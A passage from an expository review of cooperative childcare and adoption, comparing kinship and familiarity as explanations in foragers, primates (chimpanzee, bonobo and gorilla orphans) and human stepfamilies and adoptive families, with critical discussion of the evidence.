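These results better fit the view that carers gain from helping than the view that people are generally ready to help any child. If shared child-rearing had made people responsive to every infant in the group, one might expect the neediest households to get more help from non-kin. But the test is not decisive, because it measured the household's shortage of carers, not the needs of a particular baby. A neighbour might stay away from a household short of carers and still pick up its youngest child when the child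 cried.

The evidence for reciprocity is also only correlational. Friends may help each other because they enjoy each other's company, and children who like to play together bring both families into contact. Page and colleagues did account for which families had neighbouring shelters, so their study is stronger than the one on reindeer that nursed each other's calves.

The other two explanations had less support. Girls who had not yet had children did not interact with young children significantly more than other people did, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Men of reproductive age had about half as many interactions with young children as everyone else, so there was no sign that they used childcare to impress women, as male mountain gorillas might.

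### The group-service experiment

In 2014, Burkart and colleagues tested whether primates that share infant care are also more willing to help in general. They placed food on a sliding board outside a group's cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but it got nothing itself, because it could not reach the food while holding the handle and the board slid back as soon as it let go.

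The team tested 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. They scored each group by how often its members delivered food in the last two sessions, after the members had had plenty of opportunity to learn that pulling the handle would not get them food. The researchers also ran control sessions with no food on the board to check that the animals were not just playing with the handle.

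The best predictor of a species' score was how much care its infants receive from individuals other than the mother. Brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting and strong bonds between adults were all much weaker predictors. In one session, a group of lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, delivered the food in nearly 99 percent of trials. The children's scores fell close to the trend for the other primates.

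This is evidence that shared care and general helpfulness evolve together, but it is only weak evidence about help for non-kin. The marmoset and tamarin groups in which Burkart and colleagues analysed who fed whom consisted of breeders and their offspring, so most of the food went to relatives. The children are a better example because they were feeding classmates. So are some other experiments that Natural History describes, in which marmosets and tamarins were far more willing than chimpanzees to give food to animals in the next cage, including non-relatives. But handing over a treat is a much smaller sacrifice than raising an infant.

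The sample is also weak because eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group, so one unusually generous or selfish group could misrepresent its species. Results also differ between tests. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* reports that other researchers found no such helpfulness in cotton-top tamarins or meerkats, although both species breed cooperatively. Burkart and colleagues used the same procedure with every group to make the species comparable, but they accept that several different tests would be more convincing than one.

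### Whether humans are cooperative breeders

Many biologists reserve the term *cooperative breeding* for species in which sexually mature animals help others to breed instead of breeding themselves. The helpers are usually older offspring of the breeding pair, and kin selection is the standard explanation. In *communal breeding*, several mothers share the care of their young. They need not be related, because each can gain from taking turns or from joint protection against predators. People who call humans cooperative breeders may therefore assume that human care evolved for the same reasons as care in marmosets or meerkats.

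Chaudhary and colleagues argue that foragers do not fit either category well. Among the Agta, 22 percent of adults could have been having children but were not, and they accounted for only 6 percent of the contacts with young children. Among the BaYaka, the figures were 16 and 4 percent. Among the Efe, 32 percent of women of reproductive age were in this position, and they gave 12 percent of the care that did not come from mothers. More than half of the contacts in both the Agta and BaYaka camps were with people under 17. Many of these were older children in playgroups, who looked after the toddlers but were there mainly to play. Unrelated parents who share childcare come closest to another species' system, that of communal breeders, but they accounted for only about half of the contact with non-kin.

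Hrdy's broader definition counts any regular help from individuals other than the parents, and humans clearly meet it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it weakens the comparison with marmosets and tamarins, whose helpers are typically kin. These monkeys are good evidence that shared care can evolve among relatives, but much poorer evidence that it leads animals to care for strangers. Burkart and colleagues can reply that unrelated animals that join such groups help as much as the relatives do. But an unrelated animal may help for its own benefit. Natural History suggests that a subordinate female meerkat, wild dog or wolf may nurse the dominant female's pups because it makes the group more likely to tolerate her.

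Another objection is that most human helpers are kin too. Relatives provide about 70 percent of the contact in the Agta and BaYaka camps, and *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* reports that Agta children willingly share with their siblings, especially younger ones. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this, because people may prefer kin and still give unrelated children far more care than wild apes do. Unrelated people also care for children outside forager societies. Hassan et al. (2025), in *Children's Caregiving and Growth in Northwestern Tanzania*, cite studies of such carers in rich, low-fertility countries and suggest reciprocity and other direct benefits as possible motives.

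The amount of shared care also varies with work and custom. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the !Xun of Namibia, whom anthropologists have described as keeping infants close to their mothers, with the Baka of Cameroon, described as sharing care widely. The researchers followed 40 children under five for about 500 hours and noted every 30 seconds whether anyone was holding them. Mothers held children under 30 months in 27 percent of intervals among the !Xun and 28 percent among the Baka. Other people held them in 15 percent of intervals among the !Xun and 24 percent among the Baka, so even Baka mothers held their young children slightly more than everyone else combined.

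Tanaka and colleagues think Baka mothers hand over their infants more because it is hard to dig wild yams or fish with a baby on one's back. Baka women also sometimes nursed other women's infants, which !Xun custom does not permit. Three of the four women the researchers saw do this were the infant's aunt or grandmothers. They classed the fourth as non-kin because she had no genetic tie to the baby, but she was married to the younger brother of the infant's grandfather. Her case is a good example of the obligations to a spouse's relatives that Burkart and colleagues describe.

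A more basic difficulty is that humans and apes may differ more in mothers' willingness to hand over their infants than in others' willingness to care for them. In all primates, infants attract others who want to look after them, most often young females, and Natural History attributes the lack of shared care in apes to mothers' refusal to give up their infants. If so, more tolerant mothers would explain much of the difference in care, even if human adults had not become much more responsive to other people's infants. Orphans are a better test of how willing apes are to look after another's young, since they have no mother to keep other carers away.

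## Whether wild apes adopt by kinship or by familiarity

Chimpanzees that lose their mothers before age five normally die, and the survivors may be up to six years late in their physical development. Orphaned sons also have fewer offspring, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Like humans, chimpanzees can suffer for life if orphaned before adulthood*. If care follows kinship, relatives should adopt these orphans, but this is hard to distinguish from adoption by familiarity because relatives are usually also the animals the orphans know best.

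### Eighteen adoptions in the Taï forest

*Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) describes 18 adoptions over 27 years in three chimpanzee communities in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire. To count as an adopter, a chimpanzee had to stay with the orphan constantly for at least two months, wait for it while travelling, protect it in conflicts and share food with it. These criteria are demanding because adults at Taï do not normally wait for youngsters other than their own, or respond when these youngsters whimper at being left behind.

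Males carried out ten of the adoptions, although male chimpanzees usually do little even for their own offspring beyond some play and grooming. One male, Porthos, looked after a young female, Gia, for 17 months, until he died of anthrax. Taï chimpanzees walk about 8 kilometres a day, and he carried her on his back, even during dangerous encounters with neighbouring communities. Fredy, the third-ranking male in the same community, adopted three infants at different times. He shared his nest every night with one of them, Victor. One day in February 2009, he spent about two hours cracking 196 nuts and shared pieces of 79 percent of them.

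Adoption could also cause trouble with other males. Ulysse, a middle-ranking male, gave up two orphans after his rivals kept harassing them.

Boesch and colleagues could test four of the orphans that adult males had adopted. One was Fredy's own son. They classed the other three, including Gia and Victor, as unrelated to their adopters, because each orphan failed to match its adopter at two to four genetic markers. These mismatches rule out fatherhood, since a father and his offspring should share a version of every marker. But a half-brother or an uncle can also fail to match at several markers, so the test is weaker evidence against more distant kinship.

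It is unclear how much adoption helped the orphans. Adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to be alive two years after their mothers died. Boesch and colleagues think that very high mortality at Taï probably hid any benefit. They note that two orphans adopted by Brutus, the highest-ranking male of his community, grew normally. One of them, Ali, was becoming a healthy adolescent when he died in an Ebola outbreak, more than five years after Brutus took him in.

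Boesch and colleagues suggest that leopards explain why adoption is more common at Taï than in East Africa. Taï has many leopards, and its chimpanzees look after injured companions and join forces to drive leopards away. Predation may have favoured this solidarity, which then spread to the care of orphans. The same argument could explain why captive chimpanzees have seemed indifferent to others in food-sharing experiments, since well-fed captives rarely need help. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not compare adoption rates across populations with more and fewer leopards.

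### When an older sibling is available

*‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues, 2014) combined the Taï cases with new records from the Sonso community in Uganda and published records from Gombe and Mahale in Tanzania. The researchers found 36 cases of care, in two of which the mother was only temporarily absent. They deliberately included carers under 12, which are too young to count as adults.

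| Site | Older maternal sibling | Father or grandmother | No known kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taï | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Gombe | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Sonso | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mahale | no data | no data | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 20 |

In 20 of the 36 cases the carer was not known to be related to the infant, but none of the 16 orphans that had an older maternal sibling in the group went to an unrelated adult. In 11 of these 16 cases the only older sibling was immature. At Taï, for example, a six-year-old called Belle took in her 18-month-old sister within days of their mother's death. Belle waited a year and a half before an adult adopted her.

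Siblings also began caring for the orphan much sooner, after 0.3 months on average, compared with 5.2 months for other adopters. One four-year-old at Sonso spent 11 months without a regular carer before an unrelated female adopted her. But the delays varied widely, and Fredy took in all three of his infants within days.

These results are compatible with Boesch and colleagues' finding that having a close relative in the group did not make adoption more likely, because they concern who adopts an orphan, not whether anyone does. Suppose that ten orphans have an older sibling and ten do not, and that five in each group are adopted. Having a sibling then makes no difference to an orphan's chance of adoption, even if siblings adopt all five in the first group and non-kin adopt all five in the second.

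The result for the 16 orphans also doesn't show that unrelated adults would have refused them. If a sibling steps in within days, other adults may never get the chance. The Taï records may even contain an exception. Bonnie, a young female, lived first with Clyde and then with Ulysse, both probably her brothers. Clyde died and Ulysse gave her up, and a year and a half later a female whose relation to her is unknown adopted her. This counts as an exception only if Ulysse was really her brother and was still in the group.

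"Non-kin" is also a loose label, because Hobaiter and colleagues use it for any adopter with no known kinship to the orphan. Boesch and colleagues list only three of the 13 non-kin adopters at Taï as unrelated after genetic testing. In six cases the relationship is unknown, in three the adopter was a friend of the dead mother, and in the last they call the adopter unrelated without describing a test. Most of the 13 were probably unrelated to the orphans, since most pairs of chimpanzees in a community are unrelated. But adopters are not a random sample of the community, and a few unrecognised aunts or half-brothers among them would noticeably strengthen the case for kinship.

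Only a minority of adoptions at Gombe and Sonso were by non-kin, and Hobaiter and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve leopards. Taï communities are unusually cohesive, so youngsters there spend more time with adults outside their families and may form bonds with them before they need a carer. Sonso fits both explanations because its chimpanzees are less cohesive and face no significant threat from predators. Both explanations could be right if leopards cause the Taï chimpanzees to stay close together. A less cohesive community with many leopards nearby would be a better test than Sonso.

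The Sonso records also offer some evidence that adoption saves lives, but they include very few orphans that can be compared. All seven adopted orphans survived, compared with one of the four that were not adopted. However, two of those four disappeared along with their mothers and may have died with them, and three of the seven were apparently the older siblings who provided the care. Across the four sites, only the orphan's age predicted whether it survived the first year. About 95 percent of those aged four or older did, compared with 42 percent of younger ones. Comparisons therefore need to match adopted and unadopted orphans by age, because a tendency to adopt the youngest could hide a real benefit.

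### Maternal and paternal siblings

Female chimpanzees mate with several males, so many siblings share only one parent. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25 whether they share a mother or a father. Maternal half-siblings travel with the same mother and sleep near each other every night until they become independent, but paternal half-siblings grow up with different mothers and usually treat each other like unrelated animals. If relatedness alone decided who adopts, paternal half-siblings should be as willing to adopt as maternal ones.

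Hobaiter and colleagues found no adoptions by paternal siblings, and conclude that social bonds matter more than biological relatedness. They also describe Pascal, a male at Sonso who was ten when his mother died, leaving his four-year-old maternal sister, Polina. He had already spent several years travelling with the adult males and was rarely with his mother and sister. Neither he nor anyone else cared for Polina, and she disappeared less than two years later. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that kinship without familiarity is not enough.

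The absence of paternal siblings among the adopters is weaker evidence than it seems, because paternity records are incomplete and some of the untested "non-kin" adopters could be paternal siblings. It would also help to know how many orphans had an older paternal sibling available. If only a few did, it would not be surprising that none of those siblings adopted.

Even with complete records, a preference for familiar animals would be consistent with kin selection, because growing up with the same mother is a reliable sign of kinship. The comparison does, however, count against the idea that chimpanzees detect relatedness directly and choose whom to adopt on that basis.

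Kinship and familiarity are harder to separate in mountain gorillas, because young with the same father often grow up in the same group. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *For mountain gorillas, brothers and sisters are important* reports that siblings with the same mother played, groomed and stayed in contact more than those that shared only a father, who were no friendlier than unrelated pairs. Yet all siblings, including paternal ones, avoided aggression towards each other, which suggests that gorillas can detect paternal kin even though they are no friendlier to them. Maternal siblings may still know each other better, since they spend so much time near their mother.

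### Adopting a future ally

If chimpanzees adopt orphans to gain future allies, they should prefer males, because males usually stay in the community where they were born and females usually leave. But 11 of the 20 orphans adopted by non-kin in the four-site analysis were female, so Hobaiter and colleagues give this hypothesis little weight.

Pooling all the adopters may hide a preference for male orphans among adult males, who have the most use for male allies. Among orphans not known to be their kin, adult males at Taï adopted five males and one female. But there were also more male orphans. If Bonnie is counted once, the figures from Boesch and colleagues give 21 male and 12 female orphans, of which 10 males and 6 females were adopted, about half of each sex. Six orphans picked at random from these 33 would include at least five males about 27 percent of the time.

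The Taï data show no clear preference for adopting future allies, though six adoptions are too few to rule one out. An alliance would take about ten years to benefit the adopter, and several of these adoptions ended within months. Boesch and colleagues also suggest that adopting may improve a male's reputation, but they had not established that adopters sire more offspring.

### Two bonobos that adopted outsiders

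Bonobos have adopted infants that were neither close maternal kin nor members of their own group. Tokuyama and colleagues recorded two such cases in 2019 at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Marie, who was about 18, adopted two-year-old Flora while still caring for two daughters of her own. Chio, who was in her fifties and probably past menopause, adopted three-year-old Ruby. Both infants were alive and still with their adopters when last reported, 18 and 12 months later respectively.

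Neither female had the same type of mitochondrial DNA as the infant she adopted. This DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so the result rules out kinship through an unbroken line of females. Marie could still have been related to Flora through a male, but such kinship would be hard for a bonobo to detect because females mate with many males.

Familiarity does not explain Flora's adoption well either. Her mother had spent seven days in total around Marie's group, and observers saw no friendly, sexual or hostile contact between her and the group's members. The observers did not follow her before or after that visit, so they may have missed earlier meetings. Nobody knows who Ruby's mother was. Chio had no infant on 28 September and was carrying Ruby four days later, a much shorter delay than the average for unrelated chimpanzee adopters.

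Practice at mothering is an unlikely explanation, because both females had already raised young. Future alliances are a more plausible explanation in bonobos than in chimpanzees. Female bonobos form strong bonds with each other, and in this area they tend to move to neighbouring groups, so an adopted female could remain a useful contact after she left, though Chio would have had to live a long time to benefit. Chio may simply have been strongly attracted to infants. She had earlier looked after two whose mothers were ill, and had once carried a dead monkey for more than a month.

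Observers saw Flora suckle from Marie 15 times. Marie was probably producing milk, because her younger daughter was only two. Ruby suckled from Chio at least once, perhaps only for comfort.

Marie cared for Flora but favoured her own two daughters. Observers recorded her grooming Flora 13 times, her two-year-old daughter 30 times and her four-year-old daughter 53 times. Flora's age was between those of the two daughters, so age does not easily explain why she was groomed least. Caring for Flora may also have reduced the care Marie gave her own young, since her older daughter whimpered and screamed when Marie refused to carry her.

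In *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, Grueter and Pozzi (2025) describe adoption as one of the rarest forms of peaceful contact between primate groups. They note that bonobos at Wamba and Kokolopori are more tolerant of neighbouring groups than bonobos at two other sites are. This tolerance may be necessary for such adoptions, because an outsider's infant would not survive long in a group that attacked it. Observers did not see any member of either adopter's group attack Flora or Ruby.

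### An infant taken during a fight

Attraction to infants can also do harm. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting between two communities at a fruiting vine at Kokolopori in August 2024. Four females and a male from one community chased and attacked Rose, a female from the other. Fifteen minutes after the first aggression, observers saw a six-year-old from the attackers' community carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, Rouille. Nobody saw how Rouille had been separated from her mother.

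The six-year-old, a female called Curtis, carried the infant normally. Her 12-year-old brother then took Rouille and held her upside down while she screamed. He dropped her from about three metres, swung her by the arm and dragged her along the ground. After Rouille fell again, this time from about five metres, Curtis retrieved her. Soon afterwards the siblings' mother, Chapman, who had been one of Rose's attackers, began carrying Rouille.

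Chapman cared for Rouille until she died the next afternoon, and carried the body for two more days. She twice moved the infant's head towards her nipples, but observers saw no suckling, and she may no longer have had milk. Gareta García and colleagues suspect that the brother's rough handling contributed to the death, but they cannot be sure. More than a day without milk would also be dangerous for an infant of that age.

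The researchers found no maternal kinship between Chapman and Rose, and interpret Chapman's behaviour as a rapid adoption. But Rouille was not an orphan. Her mother was alive and spent part of that day in the same party as Chapman, but made no visible attempt to get Rouille back, perhaps because she feared another attack. Chapman carried and protected a stranger's infant, but did not return her to the female most likely to be able to feed her.

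### Gorillas that lose their mothers

Mountain gorillas seem to cope with the loss of a mother much better than chimpanzees. *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas* reports no detectable effect on survival among 59 young gorillas in Rwanda that were between two and eight years old when their mothers died or left. The sample is small, so a substantial effect is still possible. For females that lost their mothers between two and four, the best estimate is about twice the normal risk of death, but the uncertainty ranges from a one-third reduction to a more than sixfold increase. For males of that age, the best estimate is a lower risk than normal. The study leaves out infants under two, which depend most heavily on milk.

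The researchers compared the relationships of 31 of these orphans in the six months before and after they lost their mothers. Their time within two metres of other group members rose by 42 percent, enough to replace the time they had spent near their mothers. Friendly physical contact with others rose by only 28 percent, which left the orphans with about a third less contact overall than before.

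The orphans' ties with the dominant male strengthened most, whether or not he was their father. The orphans also grew closer to some maternal siblings, mainly subordinate adult males and young females nearing adulthood. It is unclear who started these changes, because the data show only which animals were together. The males may have merely tolerated orphans who sought them out.

Either familiarity or kinship could explain this support. A mountain gorilla group stays together, so every youngster in it knows the dominant male. But dominant males had also fathered two thirds of the 18 orphans whose paternity was known. A male that supports every orphan equally will therefore have an average relatedness to them of about 0.33 (two thirds of 0.5), even if the rest are unrelated to him, so kin selection could favour his support too.

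The benefits may last. In *Social adversity in early life has minimal, predominantly positive long-term consequences*, Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2026) examined the later social lives of 164 mountain gorillas, 50 of which had lost their mothers before the age of six. These 50 were more than twice as likely as the others to leave the group they were born in. Females that lost their mothers and stayed may have had weaker relationships with males. Otherwise Morrison and colleagues found little sign that early loss had damaged the gorillas' social lives. They did not test whether the orphans with the most support did best, so the link between support and resilience remains an inference.

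In *Does kinship with the silverback matter?*, Tamura, Akomo-Okoue and colleagues (2024) studied a group of western lowland gorillas in Gabon that took in eight young after two neighbouring groups broke up. The group's silverback, a fully adult male, already had two offspring. He was unrelated to all eight newcomers, but he neither attacked them nor drove them out.

The male's own offspring spent about 30 percent of their time within five metres of him, while the newcomers spent between 0.2 and 17 percent. Three of the younger newcomers were near him much more often in the second year. This suggests that familiarity matters, but his own offspring had also known him for longer, so Tamura and colleagues could not separate the effects of kinship and familiarity.

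A female called Randa provides a better comparison. Five of the newcomers were her full siblings or paternal half-siblings. Four had lived with her before she left their old group, and in the first year all four chose her over every other adult except their mothers. The fifth, Kotama, was born after Randa left. Kotama stayed near Randa about as little as two of the unrelated newcomers did, as we would expect if the preference depended on familiarity.

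But Kotama was only two and spent 91 percent of her time near her own mother, so she needed another adult less. The study also measured proximity rather than care. Six of the eight newcomers still had their mothers with them, and observers saw the silverback in physical contact with a youngster only twice.

### Data that would separate kinship from familiarity

Most adoption records describe the animal that adopted but contain little about those that could have adopted and did not. For each orphan, researchers need to list every potential carer in the group, how closely each is genetically related to the orphan, and how much time the two spent together before the mother died. They could then test whether a maternal sibling responds faster than an unrelated companion that knew the orphan equally well. If it does, familiarity does not fully explain adoption.

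The most useful cases would be those in which kinship and familiarity come apart:

- paternal half-siblings whose mothers were close companions, so that they grew up together
- maternal siblings who had spent little time together, like Pascal and Polina
- unrelated friends of the dead mother who had known her infant since birth

Such cases are rare, and the four chimpanzee sites produced only 36 cases of any kind over several decades. Researchers would have to pool records across sites, use the same definition of adoption, and include immature carers. They should also record whether the orphan or the carer approached first, because a persistent orphan could create a bond with an adult that had shown no interest in it.

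Researchers can extract DNA from chimpanzee droppings, as Hobaiter and colleagues did at Sonso. If samples survive from the ten "non-kin" adoptions at Taï that lack a confirmed test result, testing them could show how many of those adopters were unrelated to the orphans.

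## Whether people invest less in adopted children and stepchildren

Human families allow a much larger test than wild apes do, because millions of children live with adults who know they are not related to them. If parents cared for children in proportion to the genes they share, these children would receive less care than biological children. Adopted children and stepchildren would also receive equal care, since an adoptive father and a stepfather usually both have a relatedness of 0 to the child.

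In Finland, unlike Oceania, adopters are rarely the child's blood relatives. Lehti and Tanskanen (2024), in *The Structure of Child Adoption*, examined all 7,422 adoptions of children there between 1999 and 2021. Strangers accounted for 64 percent, partners of the child's parent for 35 percent, and extended kin for only 0.5 percent. Surveys that record a child simply as "adopted" may therefore include some stepchildren whose stepparent adopted them.

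### Violence against stepchildren

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson began testing the prediction around 1980. Children often annoy adults, and Daly and Wilson proposed that parental love usually keeps adults' anger in check. If stepparents feel less of this love, more of their conflicts with children should end in violence. *Evolutionary psychological perspectives on filicide are applicable in modern-day Norway* gives their best-known results. In Detroit in 1972, the risk of death was about 100 times as high for children living with a stepparent as for those living with two genetic parents. In Canada between 1974 and 1983, it was 70 times as high. They estimated that the risk of physical abuse was 40 times as high.

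Stepfathers very rarely kill their stepchildren. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, report that between 1974 and 1990, Canadian stepfathers beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers. This was still less than one death a year for every 3,000 children who lived with a stepfather.

The largest ratios depend heavily on estimates of how many small children have stepfathers. In New South Wales, 17 stepfathers and 11 presumed genetic fathers fatally battered babies between 1968 and 1981. Daly and Perry convert these counts into a 300-fold difference in risk, which implies about 190 resident birth fathers for every stepfather. If household surveys missed half the stepfathers, the true difference in risk would be 150-fold, which is still very large.

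Swedish records show a much smaller difference. *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) used death certificates, police files and court records to study every solved case between 1965 and 2009 in which a father or stepfather killed a child under 15. Temrin's earlier work had found no significant excess of killings among stepchildren, but this longer series did. The annual rates below divide his counts by 45 years and by the average number of children in each kind of family in 1985 and 1990.

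| Child's home | Victims | Deaths per million children a year | Killings that arose from a conflict with the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two biological parents | 114 | 2.2 | 18% |
| Mother and stepfather | 15 | 4.7 | 53% |
| Single father | 13 | 11.9 | 0% |
| Single mother (the killer was the father, who lived elsewhere) | 32 | 4.1 | 4% |

Stepchildren were about twice as likely to die as children with two biological parents, and almost six times as likely if they were under five. But children of single fathers had the highest risk, which relatedness cannot explain because those fathers were genetically related to them. Most of the deaths had more to do with the father's troubles than with his feelings for the child. About 63 percent of the biological fathers who killed also killed themselves or tried to, compared with 14 percent of the stepfathers.

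Daly and Wilson's theory is about anger at the child, so killings that began with a conflict with the child, such as an attempt to stop it crying, are a fairer test. Stepfathers committed eight of these killings and fathers in two-parent families committed 15, so the rate was nearly nine times as high for stepchildren. The true ratio is probably closer to six, because Temrin could not classify about a quarter of the deaths in two-parent families. This supports the theory, but the ratio is far below Canada's, perhaps partly because the Canadian figure covers only preschool children. The Swedish figures give good reason to doubt that any single ratio applies everywhere, though Daly and Perry call attempts to cast doubt on these effects relentless.

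Stepfathers may also be more violent to begin with. In Sweden, 7.8 percent of them had been convicted of a violent crime, compared with 3.5 percent of fathers in two-parent families. If such a conviction makes a man five times as likely to kill a child, which is roughly in line with the records of the killers in two-parent families, the higher conviction rate would raise the stepfathers' risk by only about 15 percent. However, convictions are a crude measure of violence, and of the ten stepfathers with known records who killed a child, six had been convicted of a violent crime.

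Single fathers had almost the same conviction rate as stepfathers, but none of them killed a child in a conflict with that child. This suggests that a violent past is not the whole explanation. However, there were so few single-father families that, even at the rate for stepchildren, only about three deaths would have been expected.

Comparing how the same man treats different children controls better for his character. Temrin cites a study of men who already had police records for domestic violence and lived with both stepchildren and biological children. At each level of antisocial behaviour, their odds of assaulting a stepchild were twice their odds of assaulting a biological child. The men's violent character therefore can't explain all of the difference, although the stepchildren may have been older or had more conflicts with them.

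### Stepfathers' care as mating effort

Most stepparents neither kill nor abuse their stepchildren. According to Daly and Perry, the average stepparent invests less than the average birth parent but more than nothing. If a man gains nothing through the child's genes, his help needs another explanation. The usual one is *mating effort*, meaning that his care helps him win or keep the child's mother, with whom he may later have children of his own. This is a direct benefit (D), and a similar benefit may explain why male gorillas are gentle with infants.

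The idea came from work on birds by the biologist Sievert Rohwer, who asked when a new mate should kill, ignore or adopt the previous mate's young. In migratory songbirds that rarely keep the same partner for two years, a replacement male gains little from feeding another male's chicks, and often kills them. Where pairs can last for years, a widowed female can in effect refuse to pair with a male unless he cares for her brood. Daly and Perry place humans somewhere between ignoring and full adoption. They regard the killing of stepchildren as a by-product of caring less for them, rather than as something that evolved because it benefited the killer. Their reasons are that such killing is rare, invites revenge and often follows weeks of pointless injury.

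Evidence from ordinary family life broadly supports the claim that stepparents invest less:

- In American households, children with stepmothers got fewer medical check-ups and less spending on food, while those with stepfathers lost out on big expenses such as tuition fees.
- In a German survey that *Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* describes, birth fathers invested more than stepfathers even after separating from the mother. But birth fathers who were still with her invested more than those who had left, so some of a father's effort may also be for the mother's benefit.
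- In a Dutch sample, by contrast, children were closer to their stepfathers than to their separated fathers.

Mating effort, or caring for a child to win or keep its parent as a mate, is harder to establish than lower investment. Lehti and Tanskanen found that 17.7 percent of Finnish adoptions were by stepfathers and only 1.2 percent by stepmothers, and they suggest that men adopt to strengthen their bond with the mother. But if children usually stay with their mothers after a separation, far more men than women will live with a stepchild, so stepfathers would adopt more often even if both were equally willing. Comparing adoptions per resident stepfather with adoptions per resident stepmother would be a better test.

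### Adoptive parents and the compensation hypothesis

Adoptive parents do not show the same shortfall. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) used a national American study of children in kindergarten and first grade to compare families that had two adoptive parents with other families. They looked at the money and other resources parents provided, how involved parents were with the school, and the activities they shared with the child. Families with two adoptive parents invested more than every other group, including families with two biological parents.

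Much of this advantage came from adoptive parents' higher income and education. After Hamilton and colleagues controlled for these, adoptive parents invested about as much overall as two biological parents, though they still did more of some things, such as playing games and building things with the child. To explain why adoptive parents did at least as much, Hamilton and colleagues proposed the *compensation hypothesis*, which holds that adoptive parents make an extra effort to be good parents because they know that they lack a biological tie to the child and that other people may look down on adoption.

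Another explanation is that adoptive parents are unusual. Most biological parents need no one's approval, but adopters have to want a child enough to go through a long process, and officials assess them. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2020), in *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring*, note that the assessment often covers the attitudes of the adopters' relatives too. Controlling for income does not remove this selection. Suppose the keenest tenth of would-be parents adopted and gave an unrelated child 20 percent less than they would have given their own. They might still give more than the average biological parent, and a comparison between families would miss the discrimination.

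The evidence on maltreatment has the same weakness. Tanskanen and colleagues cite a nationwide American study that found less abuse and neglect in homes with two biological or adoptive parents than in homes with a stepparent. If officials reject adoption applicants with a history of violence, adoptive homes should be safer regardless of any effect of genetic relatedness. The comparison also groups biological and adoptive parents together, so it shows little about adoptive parents alone.

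Not all studies find that adopted children do as well as biological ones. In *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?*, Segal, Li and colleagues (2015) cite research in which American families with biological children spent 5 percent more on food than families with adopted, step- or foster children. The disadvantage was as large for adopted children as for stepchildren and foster children.

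### Adopted and biological children in the same family

Comparing adopted and biological children raised by the same parents removes many differences between families. It also helps to distinguish the two explanations. If adoptive parents are simply richer and keener to be parents, they should treat all their children equally well, but if they are compensating for a missing genetic tie, they should do more for the adopted child.

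Gibson's 2009 survey, which *Adoption and parental investment* (2009) quotes, seems to support compensation. Gibson questioned parents with at least one adopted and one genetic child over 22. Every significant difference in investment favoured the adopted children, who were more likely to have received preschool, private tutoring, summer school, cars, rent, personal loans and time with sports.

Gibson attributed this to greater need. The adopted children had completed fewer years of school and were more likely to have divorced, been in trouble with the police, or had treatment for mental health or drug problems. Tutoring and summer school are often remedial, so parents may have been helping whichever child was struggling. But greater need does not reconcile the finding with the prediction that care depends on genetic relatedness, because a benefit to an unrelated child has no weight in Hamilton's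 rule, however large it is. Need can lead parents to help an unrelated child only if they already care about that child for a reason other than relatedness.

The survey is small, with 126 replies to 300 questionnaires, and parents who felt they had treated an adopted child badly may have been less likely to reply. It also relies on parents' own accounts of what they gave their children over more than two decades.

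Segal and colleagues made a stricter comparison by studying "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who grow up together. Both children had to have joined the home by their first birthday, be no more than nine months apart in age and, once at school, be in the same grade. The team excluded children whose mothers had used drugs or alcohol in pregnancy. Of the 135 pairs, 41 had one adopted and one biological child. Parents, mostly mothers, described each child using a list of 300 adjectives and a questionnaire about behaviour problems.

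In these 41 pairs, parents rated the adopted child higher on unfavourable traits but rated both children about equally on favourable ones. Segal and colleagues take the first result as support for kin selection and the second as support for compensation. Neither conclusion is secure, because the ratings may simply be accurate. The biological children also scored higher on IQ tests, which the parents did not mark, so the two groups differed in some ways. Ratings also don't directly measure investment, since a mother who calls a child stubborn may still spend every afternoon with that child. Measures of time, money or protection would be much more informative.

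Gibby, Wikle and Thomas (2021), in *Adoption Status and Parental Investments*, measured time and one kind of spending. They used statistical models to compare siblings within the same family, which cancels out income, education and anything else the siblings share. In American time-use data on 1,152 children, parents spent less time each day with their adopted children than with their biological children, whether measured as total time, one-on-one time or what the researchers classed as quality time.

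Gibby and colleagues used private schooling to measure how much money parents invested in 34,673 children. Ninety percent were treated equally, with either all or none of the siblings in the family attending private school. When only some siblings attended, adopted children were less likely to be among them.

This is the best evidence that some parents favour their biological children. It also suggests that the adoptive advantage in comparisons between families comes at least partly from who adopts. But comparing siblings controls only for what they share. An adopted child may have joined the family later or need services that a private school lacks, and a child who finds closeness difficult may spend less time with their parents. Gibson found that parents spent more money on adopted children, while Gibby and colleagues found that parents spent less time with them. Both could be right, because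 parents can pay for a tutor without spending more time with the child themselves.

Results from families that raise both adopted and biological children may also not apply to couples with only adopted children, who never have to choose between an adopted child and a biological one.

### What grandparents do

Grandparents provide a useful test because they usually have less say than parents in whether a child joins the family. An earlier European study, *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe*, found that biological grandparents invested more than non-biological ones, but it counted adopted children and stepchildren as one group. Tanskanen and colleagues separated them in two sets of European surveys. In the first, parents in nine countries reported how often their own mother or father looked after their biological children, adopted children or stepchildren.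 In the second, grandparents in ten countries reported how often they looked after the children of their own biological children, adopted children or stepchildren.

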